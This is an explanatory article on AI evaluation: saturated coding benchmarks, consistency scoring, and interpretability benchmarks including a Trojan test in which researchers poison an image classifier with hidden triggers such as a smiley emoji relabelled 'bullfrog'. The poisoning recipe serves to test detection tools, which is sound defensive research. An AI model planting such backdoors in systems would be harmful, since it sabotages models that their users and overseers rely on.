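METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's on whether Verified rejects good code. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks, they found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The results may also differ because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers judged patches that models had actually written. An unfair test doesn't change the result for a patch that is wrong anyway. As models improve, more of their patches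 for the unfair tasks should be valid, so the same faulty tests should cause a growing share of the failures.

### What developers report now

In June 2026 Anthropic was still reporting scores on both Verified and Pro. The coding results at the top of its later announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, come from two other tests. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, compared with 42.8% and 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

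FrontierCode, from the start-up Cognition, addresses the problem METR found. Anthropic says it requires a model to solve difficult tasks while meeting the standards of a high-quality production codebase. In the version Artificial Analysis uses, a patch scores zero if it fails any essential check, and otherwise between 70% and 100%. That version has only 132 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of up to about 4 points, and small leads may be due to chance.

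Artificial Analysis has dropped DeepSWE, the test it had chosen to replace Pro. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives equal weight to FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench (which tests work at the command line), and a set of questions about existing code. SWE-bench's creators have also moved on to new kinds of task, releasing ProgramBench in May 2026. According to SWE-bench's website, it tests whether models can write useful software from scratch.

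Coding has gone from one dominant benchmark to several. The newer tests cover more of what programmers do, but none has a long record of scores. Comparing 49.1% on FrontierCode with 33.2% on Verified doesn't show how much models have improved since 2024.

### Right once and right every time

Developers usually replace a benchmark with a harder one once scores approach 100%. An alternative is to keep easy questions and score them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its title plays on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder test.

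The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. A model answers every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that it would be right every time if one drew four of its six answers to each question, or 16 answers for the family. If c is the number of correct answers to a question, then

chance that all four drawn answers are right = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

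where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A question with six correct answers contributes 15/15, or 1. With five correct answers it contributes 5/15, so a single mistake in 24 answers cuts the family's score to a third.

The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the strict score, which requires a model to be right consistently. The strict score also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

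The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was mostly consistent from one attempt to the next. If its errors had been scattered at random, its accuracy of 97.8% would have given a strict score of about 70% (0.978 to the 16th power). It scored 92.4% because most of its errors came from about a dozen questions that it got wrong nearly every time. It could usually answer the close variants of those questions, so it was less consistent across similar questions than across repeated attempts at the same question. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed and about half from questions they sometimes failed.

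Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that some model had failed and that at least three of four human testers got right. Even so, individual testers answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the leading models' accuracy on a single try. The testers didn't see the variants or answer the same question repeatedly, so the exam can't show whether people would be more consistent than the models. It does show that a benchmark can still separate models after their ordinary scores have come close to the maximum.

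### How long a benchmark stays useful

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release and SWE-bench Pro after about ten. Such short useful lives are common. In Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 language benchmarks, 42.9% of those less than two years old were already highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

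Their measure of saturation would have given no warning about Pro. It is

saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

where the gap is between the first- and fifth-ranked models, and 1 means that noise could easily account for it. The five Pro scores in R&D World's table ran from 80.3% down to 58.6%. With the study's cautious treatment of test size, the standard error of that gap is about 12 points and the saturation is only 0.04. Pro seemed to be separating models very well a month before OpenAI declared 30% of it broken. A benchmark can lose its value because its answers are wrong long before it runs out of room at the top.

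Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that keep a benchmark useful. Large test sets did better, but partly because the measure depends on standard error, which is smaller for larger sets. Questions written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by online workers. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

Keeping the test set private didn't seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied private tests in a simulated market of AI companies and customers. They brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks and moved them further from it on a few. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions about what customers want, so it is still an untested hypothesis about real markets.

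Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to replace questions regularly, publish margins of error and decide in advance when to retire a test. Terminal-Bench is an encouraging example of regular updating. Its maintainers proposed repairs to 22 tasks in version 2, and Artificial Analysis was still using the benchmark, by then at version 4.1, after dropping Pro and DeepSWE. But each new version makes old scores less comparable unless someone tests the old models again, and that isn't always possible. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose their questions, but Google had withdrawn it by the time they scored the models.

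## The Trojan test: an early benchmark for interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of a coding benchmark's tests, because nobody knows the right explanation of a trained network. No designer wrote down what each of its millions of adjustable numbers is for. Suppose a tool reports that one part of an image classifier detects dogs' ears. A researcher can look at the pictures that activate that part and find many ears, but the part may be responding to fur or to anything pointed.

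For years researchers mostly judged interpretability tools by whether a few examples of their output looked plausible. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) complained that most papers used ad hoc tests instead of a shared benchmark. They built a benchmark by putting faults into a network, so they knew what the tools should find.

### The case for having a benchmark

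Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, explained the project in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety podcast. Casper expected benchmarks to make the field's goals concrete, build a community around them and show which methods were working. Image classification researchers had found many useful combinations of methods by repeatedly trying to beat the best score, but this had hardly happened in interpretability. Casper thought AI safety researchers had been making much the same promises about interpretability since about 2017, without remarkable progress. He wanted more of them to build tools that find faults in models, partly because it is easier to tell whether such a tool works.

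In *Race to the Top*, Duan (2022) made a similar case for benchmarks in AI safety research as a whole, where they were still rare. Duan argued that benchmarks would help the field track its progress and put its resources into the most productive work. They would also give researchers, especially in China, a professional reason to work on safety, and give regulators a basis for audits. Duan did not expect good benchmarks to appear quickly enough on their own, and suggested prizes and competitions to encourage them.

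DARPA had wanted much the same from its speech contests in 1987. It had an answer key because a person can listen to a recording and write down the words, but Casper and colleagues had to find a substitute.

### Planting a fault

The benchmark used Trojans, which are associations planted in a model to make it misbehave when a trigger appears. Security researchers study Trojans as a form of sabotage. They are useful for testing interpretability tools because whoever plants one knows the trigger. If a tool leads a person to that trigger, it has revealed something true about the network. An ordinary test set would miss the fault unless it happened to include the trigger.

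Casper and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and planted 12 Trojans of three types. For one patch Trojan, they pasted a smiley emoji at a random place in one of every 3,000 training images and changed the label to "bullfrog". They blurred the emoji's edges so that the network would not just learn to detect sharp edges. After two more passes through the training data, the network labelled almost any picture containing the emoji as a bullfrog.

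For a style Trojan, a program redrew the whole picture in the texture of something else, such as jelly beans. For a natural-feature Trojan, the researchers changed only labels. For example, they used an object detector to find photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled them "cicada". This type is the most realistic, because a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet data learns to associate forks with food in the same way.

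| Type | Triggers | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jelly beans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style Trojans worked on only one category of picture. The green star, for example, made the network mistake a wallet for an orangutan. To limit the effect to wallets, the researchers matched each picture of a wallet with the star and the label "orangutan" with a correctly labeled picture of something else with the same star. These Trojans simulate faults that appear only when two things occur together.

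The 12 Trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 percentage points. Someone who checked only the accuracy might have noticed that this network was slightly worse than others, but would not have known why.

### Tools that mark the important pixels

Casper and colleagues tested two kinds of tool separately. Attribution tools take one picture and score each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's classification. If the network classifies a picture of a street as a bullfrog because of an emoji in one corner, a good attribution tool should give the emoji's pixels high scores.

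The researchers gave 16 attribution tools pictures containing patch triggers. They made a correct map for each picture, with a 1 for every pixel the patch covered and a 0 everywhere else. A tool's score was the correlation between the map it produced and the correct one, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

The Trojan test compared 16 tools with an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a picture. The edge detector doesn't use the network, so its output contains no information about how the network works. Across 100 pictures and two networks, only occlusion consistently beat it. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and measures how much the network's answer changes. Five other tools did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

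This is a poor result for a popular family of methods, though the test may make occlusion look better than it is. A patch is compact and has a fixed size, whereas occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

### Tools that generate the trigger

Feature synthesis tools don't need a picture that contains the trigger. The simplest kind starts with random pixels, works out how to change each one to raise the network's score for "bullfrog", and repeats this many times. If this works, the result looks something like the emoji. But networks also respond strongly to patterns that mean nothing to people, so most tools restrict the search. Some use an image generator trained to make natural-looking pictures, and adjust the generator instead of the pixels.

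Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis tools and two of their own. One of the new tools, SNAFUE, first generates artificial patches that fool the network. It then searches about 265,000 real pictures for ones that the network represents similarly to those patches.

The researchers kept the ten best images that each tool made for each Trojan. They then showed these to 100 people and asked which of eight options the images resembled. A different 100 people judged each tool, and another 100 saw the images from all nine tools together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Casper and colleagues published the results for every Trojan, from which one can work out an average for each type:

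| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries (adjusts an image generator to make a patch that fools the network) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| A new version that retrains the generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation (best of four versions) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR (an earlier tool for finding Trojans) | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
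| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People found the trigger less than half the time with every tool, and two versions of feature visualisation did no better than guessing. The three best tools worked best on the natural-feature Trojans, although the network had learned these least reliably. The tools may have done better on these Trojans because all three use natural photographs, either directly or through a generator trained on them.

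Every tool failed on the style Trojans. People who saw the images from all nine tools picked the right style between 4% and 12% of the time, depending on the Trojan. Guessing among the eight options would have scored 12.5%, so the images were if anything misleading. TABOR had the highest style score in the table, 45% for jelly beans, but its images looked like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jelly beans than like the other seven options. Adding a "none of these" option might have revealed this.

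### How much the ranking means

A different tool did best on each type of Trojan: feature visualisation on patches, TABOR on styles and robust feature-level adversaries on natural features. The choice of Trojans could therefore determine which tool ranks first, just as dropping one task from SuperGLUE reversed the order of two systems.

Twelve Trojans is also a very small sample. The two best tools averaged 47% and 42%, but on the fork Trojan the first scored 98% and the second 1%. Because the differences vary so much from one Trojan to another, the 5-point gap between the averages has a standard error of about 13 points and could easily be luck. The gap of about 35 points between the best tool and the worst is more than three standard errors and is probably real. So the test could separate tools that work from tools that don't, but it could not rank the good ones.

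The Center for AI Safety's guide *Devising ML Metrics*, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, recommends at least a few thousand test examples, so that researchers can detect an improvement of 1%. It also advises against human judges, because they are expensive and academics need ethics approval to use them. Hendrycks and Woodside also think that relying on human judges shows that nobody has a well-formed idea of good performance. The practical objections apply to this benchmark, but the last one doesn't, since each question had one right answer and the tools were meant to help people. Casper and colleagues tried to replace the people with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, but its average confidence in the right answer was no higher than 21% for any tool.

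### Filan's objections

In the interview, Filan pointed out that an attribution tool can find a Trojan only if the user already has a picture that shows the fault. Casper agreed and said that someone with such pictures would probably do better to examine them directly. Anyone who looked through pictures of wallets labelled "orangutan" would soon notice the green stars. Casper instead defended attribution as a way to settle who is accountable for a decision. If a rejected job applicant claims that an AI system discriminated, attribution might show whether the decision depended on the applicant's race.

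Filan's point makes the tools' failure more damaging. The test skipped the hardest part of the problem by giving the tools the trigger, and most of them still did no better than a program that draws outlines.

Filan also doubted that synthesis should work at all. Suppose a network learns to recognise dogs, but 1% of its training pictures show Filan's face with the label "dog". If a tool then generates the image that most strongly activates the network's "dog" output, one would expect the image to show a dog rather than Filan. Casper replied that synthesis might at least reveal faults that no available dataset would expose. But he conceded that a search can miss rare triggers, and that the best tools, which work well because their generators have learned from existing pictures, may be little better than those pictures at revealing anything unusual.

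Casper still thought it was too early to give up on synthesis, because nobody had benchmarked these tools this way before. He favoured improving them while developing other approaches, since the field needed "a toolbox, not a silver bullet". By the same reasoning, he thought different kinds of tools would need different benchmarks.

The third objection was that the survey didn't explain how the tools worked. Filan suggested that an experienced user might read the images better. Casper called this an important gap and gave the fork as an example. One tool's images showed something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle with grey stripes behind it, and respondents tended to answer "bowl". Casper knew that stripes often have a strong effect on image networks, and thought he would have recognised the tines of a fork. When he quizzed colleagues informally, they usually got about two out of four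 right. He therefore described the survey results as "a probable floor".

That is reasonable for the better tools, but less so for tools like TABOR, whose score is probably partly due to chance resemblances between noise and the right answer.

Casper and colleagues themselves noted that networks tend to learn Trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be much harder to find. There is some evidence that the tools can find real ones, since SNAFUE showed that adding a picture of a young child could make an ordinary ImageNet network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. But the researchers didn't compare all nine tools on real faults, so it is unclear whether the best tools for finding Trojans are also the best for finding real faults.

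### The competition

*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* invited other researchers to compete between September 2023 and March 2024. The organisers offered $4,000 for the best new method that beat 49% on the same survey. They had also hidden four more natural-feature Trojans in the network and offered $1,000 for identifying each one.

Four teams entered the main contest. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists Jieun Yun and colleagues as the winners, with a new record. They had improved the tool that retrains an image generator, a method that had scored 42% in the original test. The old record of 49% had required combining all nine tools, so beating it with one was a clear advance. But the organisers had published the 12 triggers, so entrants could adjust their methods until the right answers appeared. The organisers checked each team's code, but that doesn't prevent this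 kind of tuning.

The secret Trojans were a better test because entrants had to name each trigger without a list of options and could guess only once, so nobody could do well by luck. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team and Angus Nicolson of Oxford identified all four. Two other entries identified three, and an entry that used SNAFUE identified only the spoon. The results support Filan's suggestion that the tools are more useful to people who understand them.

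The entrants had advantages that someone debugging a real network would lack. They knew which wrong answer each secret trigger produced, such as "lawn mower". Both entries that found all four triggers also compared the poisoned network with a clean one. Nicolson's method measures how sensitive a network is to a concept such as "carrot", and lists the concepts that affect the poisoned network but not the clean one. This is a sensible way to look for sabotage, but it would often miss an ordinary fault. A second network trained on ImageNet would probably have learned the same association between forks and food, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

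Entrants also ran into the difficulty Filan had described. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow found that generating the image that most strongly activated a category tended to show the category's normal features and hide the Trojan. They changed what their method maximised, but this only partly solved the problem. Yun's team and a team from Carnegie Mellon penalised images that looked like the category.

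Style Trojans remained unsolved. In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to capture a style, or that people may be unable to recognise one from the images. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing respondents pictures actually redrawn in the jelly-bean style. If people could not match those to jelly beans, no tool could pass the test.

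The benchmark attracted far fewer researchers than the ImageNet contest. The organisers ran the survey for every entrant, so the cost of human judges cannot explain the low turnout, but it does make the test harder to repeat now that the competition is over. Other Trojan contests have also been small. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) counts at most 18 teams in the detection track of a 2022 challenge, which also used image classifiers. It describes a newer contest, held with the European Space Agency, in which entrants had to reconstruct triggers hidden in models that forecast measurements over time. Casper and colleagues had hoped that researchers would next try similar tests on language models.

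## Several interpretability benchmarks at once: InterpBench, MIB, SAEBench and AxBench

Casper and colleagues could check a tool's output because they had planted the Trojans themselves. Researchers who study language models ask broader questions, such as which parts of a network carry out a task, or which pattern of activity inside it represents "France". InterpBench, MIB, SAEBench and AxBench, released in 2024 and 2025, test tools meant to answer such questions. Each benchmark has a different source of correct answers, and the source affects which tools score well.

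Language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. For each word of a text, every layer receives a list of numbers, updates it and passes it on. Parts called attention heads copy information from one word's list to another's, and other parts process each list separately. Interpretability researchers often call these numbers neurons. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that carries out one task.

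### InterpBench: a network trained around a known circuit

Researchers used to check circuit-finding methods in two ways. They could compare a method's circuit with one that people had worked out by hand, which might be wrong. They could also use Tracr, a program that translates a short algorithm directly into a transformer. The correct circuit is then known for certain, but most of the transformer's weights are zero, so a method that works on it may fail on a network that learned from data.

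Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more ordinary transformers to work the way Tracr's do:

1. They translate an algorithm with Tracr, so they know every step of it.
2. They set up a new transformer with random numbers and assign each step to one of its parts. Some parts get no step.
3. They run both networks on one input, but replace the result of one step with its result on a second input. If the two networks then give different answers, training adjusts the new one.
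4. They make the same kind of replacement in a part that has no step. If the answer changes, training adjusts the network to make that part matter less.
5. They also correct the new network when it gets an ordinary input wrong. Training continues until the network passes all the replacement checks on inputs kept out of training.

Suppose the algorithm triples a number and adds 2, so an input of 1 gives 5. Replacing the tripled value with the one from an input of 4, which is 12, changes the result to 14. The new network should also give 14 when the output of its tripling part is replaced with the one from an input of 4.

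Step 4 was new. An earlier method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues did not include it, so parts outside the intended circuit could still affect the output. For example, one such part might add the input and another subtract it. The network would pass every other check, but replacing the first part's value of 1 with a 4 would change the answer from 5 to 8.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, and all but one run short algorithms. The exception completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed a cup to" with the right name, using a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2, an early language model.

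The trained networks resemble ordinary ones much more than Tracr's do. Their weights have a similar spread of values, and their accuracy changes more similarly when researchers remove the parts that a circuit-finding method rejects. The answer key may have errors, though, because setting parts outside the circuit to zero sometimes changed the output. Gupta and colleagues concede this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true". But researchers widely consider zeroing an unreliable test, and replacing the same parts with their average values had no effect.

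Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. Each method scores every connection, and the metric is the chance that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and watches the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a switch for each part. Earlier tests on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand had found little difference between the two methods, so knowing the true circuits helped to tell them apart.

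The networks in InterpBench are very small, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, the tools at the centre of the other three benchmarks, because the networks contain too few concepts for a useful test.

### MIB: finding the parts that do the work

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to real language models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering trivial questions about colours, and answering grade-school science questions. They chose the first two because researchers had studied them heavily, and the other two to include less-studied tasks. The five models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama 3.1, and a small network with a known circuit, trained in the style of InterpBench.

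MIB has separate leaderboards for finding circuits and for finding "causal variables", the intermediate results a model is supposed to compute on the way to its answer. Each leaderboard uses a private test set.

Nobody has a list of the connections that belong in Llama's circuit for arithmetic, so the circuit track judges a circuit by its behaviour. The evaluators keep the circuit's connections as they are and replace everything else with values from an altered input that has a different answer. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still give the original answer. The measure is

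faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the model favours the original answer over the altered one, and "nothing" means that the evaluators have replaced every part. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit. The faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

A method could get a perfect result by putting the whole network in its circuit. MIB therefore plots faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One metric is the area between this curve and 1, so 0 is the best score. A method scores well on this metric by finding any part that influences the answer, including parts that push towards a wrong one. Another metric, the area under the curve, favours parts that help the model answer correctly.

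The simplest way to find important connections is to replace each one's value with its value on another input and rerun the model, but a large model has too many connections for this to be practical. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which describe how a small change in each part would affect the output. These estimates can be inaccurate because the actual replacements are large changes. A refinement called integrated gradients moves from one input to the other in several small steps and combines the estimates. Mask-optimisation methods instead learn a scaling factor for each connection, reducing as many connections as possible while keeping the model's behaviour the same.

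Attribution and mask optimisation did best. The best all-round method, a form of attribution with integrated gradients, scored between 0.00 and 0.22 (lower is better), while random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. Mask optimisation was competitive on GPT-2 and Qwen but needed too much memory for the larger models.

Researchers have since built on these results. The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models used MIB for a competition in 2025, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) says the leaderboard will stay open. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), explored combining several circuit-finding methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) then tested a new attribution method, RelP, on Llama 3.1. RelP came first on three of five tasks and second on the other two, with easy and hard science questions counted as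 separate tasks. The best existing methods already scored 0.01 or lower on names and arithmetic, which left little room for improvement.

### MIB: finding where a model carries the one

MIB's variable track tests whether a method can find the pattern inside a language model that represents an intermediate value. For example, someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper gets 12 from the last digits, writes 2 and carries 1. If a model adds this way, some pattern inside it should represent the carried 1.

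The evaluators run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the suspected pattern with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the pattern represents the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. For multiple-choice questions, the corresponding variables are the position of the right option and the letter beside it. The track also includes questions about cities from an older test called RAVEL.

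A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent a model's internal activity using only a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. It is trained without a list of concepts to find, whereas distributed alignment search learns a pattern specifically to make the predicted swaps work.

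These are the average scores across Llama 3.1's layers:

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option (easy science questions) | Carried 1 | A city's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from distributed alignment search | 74% | 54% | 58% |
| Selected neurons | 69% | 47% | 53% |
| Selected SAE features | 55% | 38% | 50% |
| All neurons in the list | 47% | 35% | 47% |

Distributed alignment search performed best overall, which is not surprising because it was the only method that used the hypothesised variable to build its features. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because Mueller and colleagues selected from both with the same procedure. The SAE features were generally no better than the neurons the SAE took as input.

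The low scores for carrying are harder to interpret. Every method performed at chance on Gemma-2, which could mean that the methods missed the carry or that the model doesn't use one. Gemma-2 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3.1 treats a number as one unit, so the two models may well add differently. This track scores methods against a human guess about how the model works, so a good method will fail if the guess is wrong.

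### SAEBench: eight ways to score an SAE

Researchers have proposed many designs for SAEs, and they mostly compared them on what SAEs learn to do in training. The original design minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (total activity of the features)

where x is the model's activity and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few features. The number λ sets the balance.

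An SAE can reconstruct its inputs accurately with few active features and still explain nothing. With unlimited features, it could give every possible input its own feature. It would then reconstruct each input perfectly with one active feature, but only by acting as a huge lookup table.

Absorption is a subtler problem. Every pig is a mammal, so activating the "mammal" feature is redundant when the "pig" feature is active. The SAE can activate one fewer feature by learning "mammal, except pigs" instead. A researcher who finds this feature may label it "mammal" and not notice that it excludes pigs.

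Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore scored SAEs on eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well if the SAE's copy replaces its activity? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it? |
| Sparse probing | Can one feature, or a few, identify a labelled concept such as a text's language? |
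| Absorption | Do general features have gaps like the one for pigs? |
| Unlearning | Can changing features remove dangerous biology knowledge but leave other knowledge intact? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Can removing a few features stop a classifier from using gender to guess a profession? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing the features for one concept leave other concepts alone? |
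| RAVEL | Can changing features make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French? |

Most of the answers come from datasets that people had already labelled with categories such as profession and language. These labels cover only a small fraction of the concepts in a language model.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably mean better scores on the others. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features at the same time. It was slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Making SAEs larger usually improved reconstruction and worsened absorption, but absorption worsened only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

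Most of these measures are still some distance from practical use. Unlearning comes closest, and even the original design was competitive on it. The unlearning test was also limited, because Gemma-2's biology knowledge was sufficient for only one of the available question sets. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight measures into one score because any weights would be arbitrary.

### Checking the measures

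A year later, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the reliability of six SAEBench measures, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin had helped create SAEBench.

Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random choices. Its scores on the new version of sparse probing hardly changed. Its TPP scores with 50 features removed averaged 0.094, but they varied so much that two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin then scored SAEs throughout their training. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR scores got worse as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a finished one.

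For the last check, Chanin used artificial activity made from 16,384 known features and included a perfect SAE built from those same features. On SCR, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one.

Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR. Two of the Matryoshka design's five wins were on these metrics, so the case for the design is weaker but not gone. RAVEL's combined score was steady when Chanin repeated the measurement, and the audit did not cover absorption.

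The audit also found that SAEBench struggles to distinguish similar SAEs, which matters because researchers usually improve SAEs through small changes to one design. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Of 34 scores, counting different settings of the same measure, only seven distinguished the four with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which SAEBench was meant to help researchers look beyond. The measures agreed moderately well about very different SAEs (a rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all about similar ones (0.08). Language model leaderboards have the same weakness near the top.

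### AxBench: steering a model towards a topic

One way to get a chatbot to mention baseball is to ask it to. An interpretability researcher can instead find the model's "baseball" feature and force it to be highly active while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares these and other ways of steering a model, and also tests how well each method can detect a concept in a text.

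The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website where language models have labelled large numbers of SAE features. For the steering test, each method tries to add a concept to the model's answers to ordinary requests. A language model then rates every answer from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether it is fluent, whether it follows the request and whether it includes the concept. The overall score is

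score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/request + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any quality makes the whole score zero. Steering therefore scores poorly if it is too weak to bring the concept into the answer or so strong that the answer becomes nonsense.

Asking the model through a prompt was the best way to steer it, followed by finetuning, which trains the model further on examples. Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, was among the best at detecting concepts. It averages the model's activity on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the pattern to look for. SAEs were not competitive on either test.

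Wu and colleagues cautioned that poor labels might be partly to blame. If Neuronpedia labels a feature "baseball" when it actually responds to scores in any sport, forcing it to be active will produce the wrong topic. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by looking for features whose activity matched the tags people had put on posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all.

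With these changes, SAEs scored about as well on several forums as LoRA, a common kind of finetuning, had in the original AxBench, but still worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs, because LoRA was tested on concepts that had not been selected for being easy to steer. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting scores rose too, but simpler labels cannot explain all of the SAEs' improvement. SAEs nearly matched prompting on the same labels in the rating for including the concept, so at least some features have the effects that good labels describe.

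Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for products. They think it is useful in research, for checking that a label is right. They also found answers that matched the intended topic but got a zero for topic match from the language model that rated them, so some of AxBench's scores are probably too low.

### What the benchmarks found about SAEs

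| Benchmark | What SAEs had to do | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIB | Isolate a variable that researchers had already named | Neurons and distributed alignment search | No better than neurons |
| SAEBench | Do well on eight measures | Other SAEs | No design best at everything |
| AxBench | Steer towards a named concept or detect it | Prompting, finetuning and difference-in-means | Well behind |

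Across the benchmarks, if researchers already know which concept they want and have examples of it, a method that learns from those examples usually beats an SAE. Distributed alignment search does so in MIB, and difference-in-means does so in AxBench. SAEBench also reports that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, although its main purpose was to compare SAEs with one another. Chanin cites a separate study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues in which a standard classifier did better than SAE features even when examples were scarce or wrongly labelled. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results and made SAEs a lower priority in 2025.

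The results from MIB and SAEBench seem to conflict on whether SAE features are better than neurons. In SAEBench's sparse probing test, every SAE clearly beat the neurons. But that test allows only a few features or neurons, while MIB's selection procedure can use as many as it needs. Both results make sense if an SAE gathers information that was spread over many neurons into a few features. This would help a person who wants to read one feature at a time, but not a program that can use hundreds of neurons at once.

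The dispute over AxBench also depends on which question is asked. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested how well SAEs could steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for the features that best matched some label and tested those. Many good steering features can exist even if a user with a particular concept in mind often won't find one for it.

None of these tests measures whether SAEs can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, which is their main attraction. To score a discovery, evaluators would need to know about it in advance. Automated interpretability comes closest because it samples features at random, but it tests only whether a description predicts when a feature is active. Even this test may be too easy, since Anton Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that SAEs with random features did as well as trained ones on automated interpretability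 and sparse probing.

### Known answers or realistic networks

In a discussion with one of InterpBench's creators, the researcher Zach Furman described a dilemma behind all these benchmarks. Researchers who train a network realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expect. They can force it to learn a particular algorithm so that they know which one it uses, but then the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic.

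Furman therefore thinks that interpretability researchers can't simply try to raise a score, as other machine learning researchers do, and have to look for ways they might be fooling themselves. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this risk in neuroscience by applying the field's standard methods to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose design is completely known. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip works.

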